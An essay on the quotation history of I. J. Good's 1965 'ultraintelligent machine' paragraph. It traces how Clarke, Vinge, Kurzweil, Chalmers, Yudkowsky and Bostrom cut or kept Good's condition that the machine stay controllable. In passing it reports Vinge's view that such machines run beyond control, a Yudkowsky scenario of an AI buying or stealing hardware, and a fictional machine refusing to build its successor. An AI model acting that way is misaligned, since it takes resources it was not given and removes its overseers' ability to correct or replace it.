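# How I. J. Good's "Last Invention" Paragraph Was Quoted, Cut and Misdated

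## Good's 1965 paper and the paragraph everyone quotes

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which a machine smarter than any person designs a better machine, which designs a better one still, soon leaving human intelligence far behind. The best-known statement of the idea is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a 58-page paper by the British statistician I. J. Good, dated 1965, in the sixth volume of the book series *Advances in Computers*. Good called the machine that would start the explosion "ultraintelligent" and described it as the last invention people would need to make.

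Writers on the technological singularity (a supposed point beyond which machines improve too fast for people to follow or predict) and on the dangers of AI have quoted Good for decades. They mostly quote one five-sentence paragraph, and they often shorten it. Shortening a quotation usually does no harm, but Good attached a condition to his most famous sentence, and leaving it out makes his claim stronger than it was. To judge whether a cut changes his meaning, readers need the full wording of the paragraph and some idea of the paper around it.

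Good was born in London in 1916, trained as a pure mathematician and finished his Cambridge doctorate in 1941. He worked his first shift at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, on 27 May that year, according to the Guardian's obituary, *Irving John "Jack" Good*. He began there as an assistant to Alan Turing, working on the German naval Enigma cipher, which he made public only in 1976 (Zabell 2023, *The Secret Life of I. J. Good*). He was the main statistician on Turing's team and later on teams under C. H. O'D. Alexander and M. H. A. Newman, according to Banks (1996), *A Conversation with I. J. Good*. After the war he became a leading Bayesian, a statistician who starts from a prior probability for a hypothesis and revises it as evidence comes in. He was a professor of statistics at Virginia Tech from 1967 and died in 2009, aged 92. He also advised Stanley Kubrick, the director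 of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, according to the Los Angeles Times's *Obituaries / Passings* notice.

### What kind of paper it is

Good calls the paper a monograph, and he means the word "speculations" in its title literally. He says in the Introduction that he will not provide a blueprint or discuss transistors or diodes. He argues that speculation should play its largest part at the start of any endeavour, and the design of an ultraintelligent machine had barely started. He expects nothing on the drawing board until "many people have talked big, and others have built small". He opens the Conclusions by cautioning that what follows is mainly his opinion.

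The paper is mostly technical. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to borrow heavily from the brain, so he spent most of his pages on how a brain might store a meaning or recover a memory, and he used a good deal of probability theory. One statistical problem he returned to was how to estimate the probability of an event that has never occurred.

Good's printed contents list has ten numbered sections, followed by the references.

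| Section | First page | What Good does in it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Introduction | 31 | States the aim, defends the speculation and outlines the rest |
| 2. Ultraintelligent Machines and Their Value | 33 | Defines the machine, argues for the explosion, and weighs the machine's cost against its worth |
| 3. Communication as Regeneration | 37 | Describes how a receiver rebuilds a garbled signal, and treats the understanding of words as a case of the same process |
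| 4. Some Representations of "Meaning" and Their Relevance to Intelligent Machines | 40 | Compares several ways of representing what a statement means, and settles on a physical one inside the brain or machine |
| 5. Recall and Information Retrieval | 43 | Treats remembering as a statistical search, like finding a document by its index terms |
| 6. Cell Assemblies and Subassemblies | 54 | Modifies the psychologist D. O. Hebb's theory that groups of neurons firing together embody thoughts |
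| 7. An Assembly Theory of Meaning | 74 | Proposes to measure a statement's meaning by its effect on which thought comes next |
| 8. The Economy of Meaning | 77 | Argues that storing meanings takes far less room than storing every sentence that expresses them |
| 9. Conclusions | 78 | Collects Good's opinions, including a forecast of when someone will build the machine |
| 10. Appendix: Informational and Causal Interactions | 80 | Sets out the mathematics of how events bear on one another |

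The technical body of the paper, Sections 3 to 8 and the appendix, fills about 44 of its 58 pages. Section 6, on the theory of neural assemblies, takes up twenty of those. The reference list has more than a hundred items, 29 of them by Good. The famous paragraph (from here on, the passage) opens Section 2, on page 33, and is about 110 words long.

The passage is also not an obvious summary of the paper. Virginia Tech reissued material from the paper as a technical report in 2005. For the abstract in the catalogue record of Good's reprinted text, the university used the start of the Introduction, which deals with brains and artificial neural circuitry. The abstract does not contain the words "intelligence explosion" or "last invention". A reader who found the paper through that record would take it for a work on the theory of the brain, written with machines in mind, which is roughly accurate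 by page count.

### The passage, sentence by sentence

Two pages of Introduction come before the passage. Their first paragraph is a single sentence: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." Good neither defends this claim nor defines "ultra-intelligent machine" before turning to the need for a better understanding of the brain. A few lines later he says that ultraintelligent machines will design all the later machines, so the idea of machines designing machines appears before Section 2. The passage reads as follows.

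1. The definition. An ultraintelligent machine is one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This is a very high bar. For every intellectual activity and every person, the machine has to do the activity far better than the person does. A program that beat every grandmaster at chess and could do nothing else would not qualify, and neither would a machine that merely equalled a brilliant human being across the board. Good stipulates what the word is to mean and at this point claims nothing about whether anyone can build such a thing.

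2. The step to an intelligence explosion. Designing machines is one of the intellectual activities that the definition covers, so an ultraintelligent machine "could design even better machines". After a semicolon Good continues that there "would then unquestionably be" an "intelligence explosion" (the quotation marks around the phrase are his), and that it would leave human intelligence far behind. He closes the sentence with a bracket that cites three of his own earlier writings.

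3. The "last invention" claim. "Thus the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make", Good writes, and after a comma he adds a proviso: the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". That proviso is the docility condition. It belongs to the same sentence as the claim, and the claim holds only if the condition does.

4. The remark about science fiction. Good finds it "curious that this point is made so seldom outside of science fiction".

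5. The advice. "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously."

Directly afterwards Good answers some objections and then turns to what the machine would be worth.

The five sentences depend on one another more than a quick reading suggests. In sentence 2, Good calls the design of machines one of "these" activities, meaning the activities in his definition, and his inference works only because the definition covers all of them. If a writer drops sentence 1, a reader may take "ultraintelligent" to mean only "extremely clever". It would then no longer follow that the machine designs machines better than people do, because it might be extremely clever at something else.

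Sentence 3 begins with "Thus", which makes the "last invention" claim a conclusion from the explosion: people can leave inventing to machines because machines will by then do it better. A quotation that omits sentence 2 leaves the claim without this argument. In sentence 4, "this point" refers back to the earlier sentences, but Good does not say exactly how much it covers, so readers have to infer that from the surrounding wording. The point that Good finds so rarely made can include the problem of keeping the machine under control if the quotation keeps the docility condition. Without the condition, readers will suppose that he is complaining only about neglect of the explosion or of the last invention.

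Sentence 3 is also unusually easy to cut badly, because the condition comes at the end, after a comma, and everything before the comma is already a grammatical sentence. A writer can put a full stop after "make" without the cut showing. If Good had begun with "Provided that the machine is docile", anyone dropping the condition would have had to skip the beginning of his sentence.

### Cuts, splices and paraphrases

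Writers who use the passage without printing all of it alter it in one of four ways, or in several at once.

- A marked cut is an omission that the writer shows, with an ellipsis or brackets: "would be left far behind … Thus the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention".
- A silent cut is an omission that the writer does not show: "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make", closed with a full stop, as if Good had ended there.
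- A splice joins two sentences from different places and prints them as one quotation: the opening sentence from page 31, say, with sentence 3 from page 33 straight after it inside the same quotation marks.
- A paraphrase gives the claim in other words, without quotation marks: Good thought that people could stop inventing once they had such a machine, so long as it would explain how to control it.

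A cut to Good's paragraph is harmless if the remaining words still support the claim they supported in his text, and harmful if they support a different one, whether stronger, weaker or about something else. The motives of the person quoting don't affect this test. People cut for length or copy from somebody who has already cut, and a harmful cut made in good faith misleads readers as much as a deliberate one.

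The website organism.earth makes both kinds of cut in a single quotation. Its page headed *All quotes from Irving John Good's* prints the first three sentences of the passage without marking either omission. The first cut removes the bracket with three references from the end of sentence 2. This leaves the argument intact, since Good offered those references only as further reading. The second cut removes the docility condition, so sentence 3 ends at "make". Good claimed that no further invention will be necessary *if* the machine is docile enough, but the website's version makes that claim unconditional. Somebody who thought docility unlikely could accept Good's claim and still reject the website's version.

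An ellipsis after "make" would have helped only a little. It would have shown that something was missing, and a careful reader might have looked it up. But the missing words are a condition, and the reader could as easily have taken the dots for a digression or another bracket of references. Marking an omission is good scholarly practice because it lets readers check for themselves, but a marked cut can still change the claim and do harm. The references were cut silently, and that was harmless.

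Good's docility condition qualifies his claim about the last invention but not his claim about the explosion, since sentence 2 does not make the design of better machines depend on anyone's being able to control them. Under the test, a writer who quotes only sentences 1 and 2 therefore removes no condition from the quoted claims, even though the word "docile" never appears. A writer who wants only the definition can likewise quote sentence 1 alone. Dropping sentences 4 and 5 is usually harmless too, because the claims about the machine are complete without them. It would matter in an argument about how people received the idea in the early 1960s, or about how seriously Good took its fictional versions, because those two sentences are the part of the passage that bears on such questions.

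Splices deserve more suspicion because joining two accurately quoted sentences can change the claim. In the example above, "Thus" would follow the sentence about human survival, so a reader would think that Good inferred his "last invention" claim from the need to survive, when he inferred it from the intelligence explosion.

A paraphrase has no omitted words to point to, but one can still check whether its wording supports the original claim. Even a small change can alter the meaning. Good wrote that the machine is the last invention people "need" make. Replacing "need" with "will" turns a statement about what people could safely leave to machines into a prediction that they will never invent anything again, which a reader might even take as a prediction of the end of humanity.

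Other changes don't affect the meaning. In the printed version of the opening sentence, "ultraintelligent" breaks at the end of a line, so it has a hyphen. Robert Bradbury's 1999 web transcription keeps the hyphen even though the word is now in the middle of a line, and so does organism.earth, which hints that the site took its text from a transcription and not from the printed page. Such slips help trace who copied from whom.

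A writer who quotes all five sentences exactly has still chosen where to begin and end. The paper's opening sentence comes two pages before the passage, and Good's estimate of the machine's value comes a few paragraphs after it. Leaving them out does not alter the quotation. It becomes a problem only when a writer uses the passage as evidence of Good's general view, for instance that he was hopeful or fearful about such machines. The passage then has to be checked against the whole paper, just as a shortened quotation is checked against the full sentence.

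## The first extracts: Arthur C. Clarke in 1968 and Vernor Vinge in 1993

Arthur C. Clarke, the science-fiction writer who had just written *2001: A Space Odyssey* with Kubrick, used Good's claim about the last invention without its condition in *The Mind of the Machine*, published in Playboy in December 1968. The essay is about what people will live for once machines do their thinking. Vernor Vinge's essay on the singularity came 25 years later, so the habit of shortening the claim is older than the literature now associated with Good.

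Clarke describes the intelligence explosion before he mentions Good. He writes that once machines become properly intelligent, there will be "a kind of chain reaction", because they will rapidly improve themselves. He predicts that the ultraintelligent machine will replace the merely intelligent one within a few computer generations, each perhaps only months long. He uses Good's word "ultraintelligent" without defining it and presents the argument from the second sentence of Good's paragraph as his own view.

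Clarke introduces Good only after this, as a scientist who has thought hard about the matter. He quotes Good as having written "If we build an ultraintelligent machine, we will be playing with fire", and as adding that people have played with fire before and that it helped to keep the other animals at bay. Clarke answers that this time we may be the other animals. He then reports Good's belief that the survival of civilisation may depend on building such machines, since minds better than ours could deal with whatever puzzles or troubles us. Clarke introduces a second quotation with the words "as he puts it" and calls it elegiac: "The first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need make." The quotation ends there, without Good's condition that the machine be docile and without an ellipsis to mark the cut.

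Clarke's phrase "as he puts it" makes the quoted line read as a restatement of Good's belief about survival. This is much like the invented splice described earlier, except that Clarke paraphrases the claim about survival and quotes only the line about invention. His readers would gather that no further inventions will be necessary because the machine can solve every problem, whereas Good's reason was the intelligence explosion. Clarke also presents the quoted claim in a stronger form than Good's passage does, and he softens the claim about survival by writing "may depend" where Good has "depends" and leaving out "early".

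By omitting Good's proviso about docility, Clarke's line makes a conditional claim unconditional. Clarke does raise the problem of control in the Playboy essay, but in the words of Marvin Minsky, an AI researcher at MIT. He quotes Minsky's doubt about "whether or not we could retain some sort of control of the machines" and draws attention to Minsky's ominous aside, "assuming that we would want to". So a reader in 1968 learned that the machines might escape control, and that Good thought them dangerous, but not that Good had made his "last invention" claim depend on control. Clarke calls "need" the operative word and uses it to move on to a future in which necessity no longer drives people, a transition the proviso would have interrupted.

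### Where Clarke's wording came from

Clarke's version also omits a word from the passage, in addition to the condition. Good wrote "need ever make" on page 33, and Clarke has "need make". Good used the shorter form himself 45 pages later, in the Conclusions, where he called it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century "and that it will be the last invention that man need make".

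Clarke may simply have shortened sentence 3. He or an editor at Playboy would have removed "Thus" from the start and the condition from the end, and dropped "ever". This explanation requires few assumptions, because "ever" only adds emphasis and people easily drop such a word when they quote from memory or trim a line. Clarke also seems to have been loose with exact wording. He mentions a paper by Good called "Can an Android Feel Pain?", but Good's own reference list has a 1962 chapter titled "The mind-body problem, or could an android feel pain?".

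Or Clarke may have combined the two passages, taking the start of his line from page 33 and the end from page 78. He could also have written it without page 33, by condensing the opening paragraphs of the Conclusions. Two sentences after the forecast, Good begins another sentence there with "The first ultraintelligent machine". In that case Clarke would not have dropped the docility condition, because Good does not repeat it in the Conclusions. He would have dropped "more probable than not", turning a forecast into a flat statement.

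Good may also have published the short line himself somewhere else. He returned to the subject often and worded it differently each time. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, a research report for IBM, Good (1959) had already predicted an "explosion" once a machine was good enough to design a better one. He thought that people would no longer have to work and that the result might be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. The important thing would be to give them "the aim of serving human beings". That statement does not include Clarke's line, but it shows that the 1965 paragraph was one of several versions.

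The quotation about playing with fire makes a separate source more likely, because it does not come from the Introduction, Section 2 or the Conclusions of the 1965 paper, where Good discusses what the machine might do for people or to them. Clarke probably had another text by Good, possibly "The Logic of Man and Machine", an article that Good published in *New Scientist* in 1965. *Can machines become more intelligent than man?* (Toon, 2016) describes the article as a reply to the common view that a machine could never be as intelligent as a person. The date and subject fit, and a remark about fire and animals would suit a popular weekly. But Toon quotes nothing from the article and Clarke names no source, so the connection is a guess until somebody finds either quotation there. Clarke may also have heard the "last invention" line from Good in person, since Good had advised Kubrick on the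 film that Clarke co-wrote.

The line in Playboy lacks the condition, and Clarke probably cut it. That is still the simplest explanation, though not by a wide margin. If Good printed the short line himself, then Clarke quoted him correctly and Good left out the condition.

### What Vinge printed

Vinge, an American mathematician and science-fiction writer, quoted Good at much greater length. He wrote *The Coming Technological Singularity* for a March 1993 symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. He argued that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards.

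Vinge quotes Good in a short history of the idea, arranged by decade. For the 1950s he cites the mathematician John von Neumann, whose colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with him about technology accelerating towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not continue as we know them. Vinge welcomes the word but thinks von Neumann meant ordinary progress, whereas he himself considers superhuman intellect the essence of the singularity. For the 1960s he quotes Good, who adds a superhuman intellect and a process by which it leads to greater ones. After the quotation Vinge remarks that Good "captured the essence of the runaway" but did not pursue its most disturbing consequences, which is where Vinge's own thesis begins.

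Vinge quotes the first three sentences of the passage, including the docility condition. After an ellipsis, he gives the forecast sentence, ending it with a full stop after "make". Apart from one typing slip, every word is Good's.

Unlike Clarke, Vinge needed Good's condition for his argument. Directly after the quotation, he objects that such a machine would not be humankind's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits. He is in effect denying that the condition will hold, so readers must have seen it to follow the objection. Later he is less fair to Good. He describes a proposal by the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler, to confine superhuman machines and use their results safely, as Good's ultraintelligent machine "with a dose of caution", although the condition he had quoted a few pages earlier was itself a caution.

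Vinge left out four things, and he marked two of the omissions with the same three dots.

Vinge dropped the three bracketed references at the end of sentence 2 without marking the cut. The same cut did no harm on organism.earth, but Vinge was quoting Good to show when people recognised the idea, and the references are evidence of that. Good cites a book review he wrote in 1951, the IBM report of 1959 and a later chapter on the social implications of AI. Two of the three date from the 1950s, when, according to Vinge, "very few" saw what was coming. Good was one of those few, but a reader of Vinge's essay would suppose that he arrived at the idea in the 1960s.

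Vinge's ellipsis replaces Good's two sentences about science fiction. Dropping them is usually harmless too, and here it mainly weakened Vinge's own case. In his next paragraph, he suggests that science-fiction writers were perhaps the first to feel the concrete impact of the idea. Good's 1965 complaint that hardly anybody outside science fiction made the point would have supported this well.

The same dots also cover the 45 pages between the passage and the forecast sentence, including the rest of Section 2 and the whole technical body of the paper. Most readers take an ellipsis to stand for a paragraph at most. The cut also omits Good's warning, at the start of the Conclusions, that they are mainly his opinions. In Vinge's block the forecast looks like the next step of an argument in which Good has just used the word "unquestionably", so it appears firmer than it does on page 78. Joining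 the passages also has an opposite effect, because a reader who has just read the docility condition will probably apply it to the second mention of the last invention, where Good attached no such condition. Both effects are small because Vinge's quotation keeps the forecast's main qualification, "more probable than not".

Vinge's last omission is at the end of the quotation. Good's forecast continues after "make" with "since it will lead to an 'intelligence explosion'", and Vinge cut this reason without marking the cut. The reader loses almost nothing, because the quotation mentions the explosion two sentences earlier. If Vinge had quoted the forecast sentence alone, the cut would have left the claim about the last invention with no support.

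Vinge does not comment on the date in the forecast he added. He says in the same essay that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005, so he evidently expected Good's forecast to fail. He also repeats the writer Charles Platt's complaint that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, which applies to Good's forecast, then 28 years old.

### Three versions of the essay

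Vinge's essay exists in several texts, and the quotation is not the same in all of them. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) is a shortened and polished version of the symposium paper, and appears to be the text that *Whole Earth Review* published in its Winter 1993 issue. A chapter in the anthology *The Transhumanist Reader*, also titled *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013), includes comments that Vinge added in 2003. The anthology's credit line gives the title and occasion of the symposium paper, but the chapter's wording follows the revision. A writer who cites "Vinge 1993" could therefore be using any of the three.

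| Version | Sentence 1 | References after sentence 2 | Join before the forecast sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symposium text, March 1993 | "any any man" | Dropped without a mark | Three dots on a line of their own |
| Revised text, 1993 | "any man" | Dropped without a mark | Ellipsis within one paragraph |
| Anthology reprint, 2013 | "any man" | Replaced by an ellipsis and a note in brackets | Ellipsis within one paragraph |

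The revision corrected the doubled "any" but made it harder to notice that two extracts had been joined. In the symposium text, as it now appears on the web, the dots and a new paragraph separate them. In the revised text, the forecast directly follows the docility condition, as if Good had skipped a sentence or two. All three versions end at "make" with a full stop.

Readers learn from the anthology's bracketed note that Good "cites three of his earlier papers" at that point. One of them is the book review, though the note doesn't name any of the three. Unlike the two earlier versions, the anthology shows that the idea has a history before 1965.

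Vinge explains in an endnote that he "took a close look" at Good's paper while preparing the comments, and found it even more insightful than the quotation. He was struck by Good's suggestion that people and machines might work in close partnership, for instance as chess-playing teams, until an ultraintelligent machine arrives. He also noticed that Good wanted to shuffle the pieces' starting positions so that a program could not win just by storing the openings. Vinge's 1993 essay had recommended, without mentioning Good, that chess tournaments admit teams of people and computers. Good discusses chess players working with machines in the fifth paragraph after the passage. Vinge may have read it once and forgotten it, but it seems more likely that he worked from the extract or from notes in 1993 and went back to the surrounding pages only ten years later.

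Vinge was open about relying on memory for another point. The symposium text credits Good with a "Meta-Golden Rule", which Vinge paraphrases as treating your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors. In the list of sources he writes "Help!" and admits that he cannot find where Good said it. He repeats the rule in the anthology, still without having found the reference. Clarke gave no such warning about either of his quotations.

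### What a doubled "any" can show

A slip like "any any man" helps trace who copied from whom. Correct wording is little evidence of where a writer found the passage, since the printed paper and every careful copy have the same words. But if two texts have the same mistake in the same place, and Good did not make it, they probably have a common source other than his paper, because two writers are unlikely to make so arbitrary a slip independently.

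Invented numbers make the reasoning clearer. Suppose that half the writers who take Good's sentence from Vinge use the symposium text, and that half of those miss the extra word. A quarter of all the writers who copy Vinge then print "any any". Suppose also that one in 10,000 writers who type the sentence from Good's own paper doubles that word by accident. The error is then 2,500 times as likely from a writer who copied Vinge as from one who used Good's paper, so it is strong evidence of copying.

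Printing "any man" correctly doesn't show that a writer opened Good's paper. Practically everyone who used Good prints it correctly, but so do three-quarters of those who copied the quotation from Vinge. Copyists can use the revised text, correct "any any" as they type, or have an editor correct it. The correct wording is only about a third more likely from a reader of Good than from a copyist, which is too small a difference to support a conclusion.

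The presence of the slip shows that a text descends from the symposium version, but the writer may have copied the passage secondhand without ever seeing Vinge's essay. Vinge could also have copied the mistake from an earlier transcription. That would be the better explanation if a text from before 1993 turned up with the same doubled word.

Other kinds of copying errors can also help identify a quotation's source. Toon prints the opening sentence of Good's paper with "ultra- intelligent". The hyphen comes from a line break in the printed paper, and the stray space suggests that Toon, or whoever he copied from, pasted the sentence from a scan. Vinge does not quote the opening sentence, so Toon must have found it elsewhere. Toon also quotes the first three sentences of the passage, with the docility condition and a single "any". These could have come from the same scan or from a corrected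 copy of Vinge.

Cuts can also help trace a quotation's source, but some are much better evidence than others. The missing references are almost no help, because anyone quoting for a general audience is likely to remove them. "Need make" without "ever" is little better, because it appears in Good's Conclusions and all three versions of Vinge's essay as well as in Clarke. Vinge's splice is much stronger evidence, because a writer working independently would have to choose the same two extracts from a 58-page paper, put them in one quotation and end the second at the same comma. All three versions have the splice, so it can identify a reader of Vinge even when the quotation does not repeat "any".

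## How Kurzweil, Yudkowsky, Bostrom and academic writers quoted Good

Four prominent writers quoted Good's paper between 2005 and 2014. Unlike Vinge, they each printed the first three sentences of the passage without joining the forecast to them. Three of them left out the docility condition and put a full stop after "make", as Clarke had in 1968.

The earliest of these quotations is in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), in which the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicts that people will merge with their machines. The philosopher David Chalmers presented Good's argument to other philosophers in *The Singularity* (2010). Eliezer Yudkowsky named Good, without quoting him, in a 2007 blog post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Californian organisation where he works on the risks of AI. He later quoted Good in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) to introduce the research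 problem of how fast an intelligence explosion would go. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, quoted Good near the start of a history of the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014), and was the only one of the four to keep the condition.

| Writer | Year | Sentences printed | Docility condition | Marks for omissions | Source and date given | What the writer uses Good for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
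| Kurzweil | 2005 | 1, 2 and 3 | Cut | None | Title of the paper, 1965 | Epigraph to an account of the singularity |
| Yudkowsky, for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute | 2007 | None (names Good only) | – | – | None | Example of someone who expects an intelligence explosion |
| Chalmers | 2010 | 1, 2 and 3 | Cut | None | Title, *Advances in Computers* volume 6, 1965 | The basic argument for an explosion |
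| Yudkowsky | 2013 | 1, 2 and 3 | Cut | None | Title, 1965, with a link to the full text | A thesis that still lacks a formal model |
| Bostrom | 2014 | 1, 2 and 3 | Kept | None | 1965, with an endnote | Perhaps the first statement of the idea |

All four writers also dropped the bracketed references at the end of sentence 2 without marking the cut. For Chalmers and Yudkowsky, who discuss the argument and not its history, the omission is harmless, as it was on organism.earth. It matters slightly more for Bostrom, as it did for Vinge, because Bostrom suggests that Good may have been the first to set out the essentials of the idea, and the references lead back to the 1950s.

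### The missing condition

The shortened quotation has 73 words, and the condition would have added sixteen. Lack of space is a poor explanation for the cut, because a writer who needed to save words could have dropped all of sentence 3 and saved another fourteen. Kurzweil, Chalmers and Yudkowsky did not need sentence 3 for what comes next, since none of them follows the quotation with an argument about invention. They probably kept it because it is the memorable part.

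The cut is most misleading in Kurzweil's book because of where he put the quotation. He opens a section with three epigraphs. In the first, the computer scientist Mark Miller tells Eric Drexler that things are going to be really different. The second is a paragraph from Vinge's 1993 essay, which ends by describing "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control". The third is Good's three sentences, without the condition. Readers will naturally assume that Vinge and Good are describing the same event and take the same view of it.

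The two epigraphs conflict once Good's condition is restored. Good claimed that people need invent nothing more if the machine tells them how to control it. If the runaway is beyond any hope of control, that condition fails and his conclusion about the last invention no longer follows. Vinge quoted the condition in 1993 and objected to it, but Kurzweil's version omits it, which hides the disagreement.

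Kurzweil may have good reason to disagree with Good's condition, but that doesn't justify altering Good's claim, especially when the quotation is there to show what earlier thinkers believed. Good imagines a machine advising people on how to manage it. Kurzweil expects people to merge with their technology and grow vastly smarter along with it, which would leave nobody separate from the machine to control it. He does warn that the singularity will amplify people's ability to act on their destructive inclinations, but that is a worry about misuse, not about losing control of a machine.

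Chalmers makes the same cut, but his readers are unlikely to conclude that such machines are safe, because he lists the end of the human race and an arms race of warring machines among the possible outcomes. He recommends proceeding very carefully, by building suitable values into machines and creating the first human-level and superhuman systems inside virtual worlds. The cut does mislead readers about Good. It gives the impression that he announced the last invention in 1965 without considering control, and that Chalmers added this concern in 2010. It also hides a difference between them. Chalmers relies on people to arrange the safeguards before the machine exists, whereas Good's condition has the machine itself explaining how to keep it under control.

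Yudkowsky's cut is the most surprising, since he has spent much of his career on the problem that Good's condition raises. He introduces the extract as "the paragraph" in Good's paper, so readers will assume it is complete, but he prints only three of the paragraph's five sentences and cuts the last of those three short. In a footnote a few pages later, he says that whether a powerful AI is good or bad depends on its goals, which may depend on whether its programmers have solved the problem of "Friendly AI", his name for an AI with goals that are safe for people. He adds that this large discussion is beyond the scope of his own paper.

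That footnote suggests that Yudkowsky had an innocent reason for the cut. He wanted to separate how fast machines would improve from what goals they would have, and Good's sentence 3 mixes the two subjects. He could have separated them cleanly by stopping after sentence 2, since sentences 1 and 2 are entirely about improvement. By cutting in the middle of sentence 3, he kept a claim about what the machine would mean for people but dropped the condition about the machine's behaviour.

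Worry about dangerous machines therefore doesn't predict whether a writer kept Good's condition. Yudkowsky cut it and Bostrom kept it, although both regard an uncontrolled superintelligence as a grave danger. Vinge, who thought control hopeless, also kept it. Four quotations are too few to show a trend, but they are enough to rule out a clean split between optimists who cut the condition and pessimists who kept it.

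### Good's argument in other words

These writers also restated Good's argument, and some of the restatements are less faithful than the quotations. In the history that follows his epigraphs, Kurzweil says Good described an explosion that results when intelligent machines design their next generation without human intervention. Kurzweil replaces Good's "ultraintelligent" with "intelligent", but Good's inference depends on the stronger word, because a merely intelligent machine might be no better at design than the engineers who built it.

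In the third paragraph of Section 2, Good does connect a machine as intelligent as a man to an ultraintelligent one. He was answering the physicist B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in August 1962 that nobody had any reason to build the first kind, since it is easier to make human brains the usual way. Good agrees that a machine with ordinary attainments would be uneconomical, but he thinks that if people could build one, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. Kurzweil's version therefore has some basis in Good's thinking, but it relies on an estimate that Good called only "fairly probable". Good reserved the word "unquestionably" for what happens once the ultraintelligent machine exists.

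Chalmers also sets a lower threshold than Good. He says the key idea is that a machine more intelligent than humans will be better than humans at designing machines. This treats intelligence as a single quantity, so a machine with more of it is better at everything, including design. Chalmers says he assumes such a measure for simplicity and that someone might reject it. Good doesn't need the assumption at this step, because his definition covers each intellectual activity separately.

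In the abstract of his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky attributes to Good the thesis that a sufficiently advanced machine "could" build a smarter version of itself, which could build a smarter one still, and that the process could continue until it had vastly exceeded human intelligence. Good's own claim was stronger. He used "could" only for designing better machines, and wrote that the explosion "would then unquestionably" follow. Yudkowsky knows the difference, remarking just after the quotation that many people have "gone on to question Good's unquestionable". He then compares the explosion with two other outcomes, in which self-improvement soon fizzles out or merely speeds up the economy. He treats Good's claim as a hypothesis that still needs testing. Chalmers relies on Good more heavily, citing the quoted reasoning to support a premise of his own argument.

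The abstract also describes a machine that builds a smarter version *of itself*. Good's passage describes machines designing better machines but doesn't mention self-improvement. He discusses that one paragraph later, in response to a science-fiction story about a machine that refused to design a better one because it did not want to lose its job. Good replies that even an egotistical machine could "gradually improve itself out of all recognition, by acquiring new equipment". Yudkowsky's summary is closer to this reply than to the sentences he quoted, and in one of his own scenarios an AI improves itself by buying or stealing access to more hardware.

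Yudkowsky's earlier, looser post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute divides writers on the singularity into three schools and gives each a core claim and a strong claim. The "Accelerating Change" school includes Kurzweil, who extrapolates smooth curves of technological progress. The "Event Horizon" school includes Vinge, who holds that nobody can predict what minds smarter than ours would do. Yudkowsky lists Good and himself as the two advocates of the third school, "Intelligence Explosion."

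The post gives the core claim of Good's school as the idea that technology which improves intelligence will feed on itself. Its example is people with brain-computer interfaces who use their improved minds to design better interfaces. Good's passage has nothing like this, because his machine surpasses human intelligence and does not raise it. In the strong claim, each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and progress speeds up from the pace of neurons to that of transistors. Good's passage gives no rate or timescale. A reader of the post could easily credit Good with a theory of human enhancement and a condition for a chain reaction, but he contributed only the general idea of the feedback and the name for it.

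The post is still useful for judging Kurzweil's epigraphs. Yudkowsky argues that the three schools' core claims support one another but that their strong claims mostly conflict. For example, extending Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) past the arrival of superhuman AI to make predictions about 2099 contradicts the strong version of the intelligence explosion, in which progress would by then be much faster than the old trend. He complains about people who mash the schools together into "Singularity paste". He doesn't cite Kurzweil's book as an example, but its epigraphs put Vinge and Good side by side at the head of an account built on smooth exponential curves.

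The least accurate restatement is in Uziel Awret's *Introduction* to a journal issue about Chalmers's paper. Awret writes that Good "predicted the coming of a technological singularity", and gives as proof the first three sentences of the passage without the docility condition. Those sentences only define a kind of machine and describe what would follow if somebody built one, so a person who was certain that nobody ever would could accept all of them. Good made his prediction 45 pages later and put it no higher than "more probable than not". The word "singularity" is not Good's either, and Awret credits Vinge in the next sentence with introducing it in 1983.

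### What they used from the rest of the paper

Of the four, only Chalmers accompanies the quotation with a claim from elsewhere in Good's paper. To show that his own estimate is cautious, he lists other writers' dates for very intelligent machines, beginning with Good, who "predicts an ultraintelligent machine by 2000". He then gives Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030, Yudkowsky's 1996 prediction of a singularity by 2021, and Kurzweil's date of 2030 for human-level AI. Chalmers's own estimate is only that human-level AI will arrive within centuries.

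This paraphrase omits Good's qualification, "more probable than not". Somebody who uses that phrase may think an event only 55 per cent likely, so its failure to happen counts less against him than if he had simply predicted it. The difference hardly matters for Chalmers, who needs only to show that others have been bolder than he is. But readers who rely on Chalmers's list for Good's record as a forecaster will judge Good too harshly.

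Chalmers's use of the forecast is weak evidence that he had read the Conclusions of the 1965 paper. His bibliography includes Vinge's 1993 essay, where the forecast sentence comes straight after the passage, so he could have found it there without opening Good's paper. His entry for Good names the volume and its editors but gives no page numbers, as one would expect if he had worked from a web copy.

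Good's remarks on science fiction, in sentences 4 and 5 of the passage, would have been very useful to Chalmers. In his first footnote after the quotation, Chalmers says that such scenarios have antecedents in science fiction and mentions John Campbell's story "The Last Evolution" (1932). Soon afterwards he complains that academics have largely ignored the singularity, that Good's article was "largely unappreciated at the time", and that the discussion has gone on mostly in internet forums, popular books and workshops. Good had made nearly the same complaint in 1965, when he found it curious that so few people outside science fiction raised the point. If Chalmers had quoted the whole paragraph, he could have shown that the neglect was already 45 years old and that Good was the first to complain of it.

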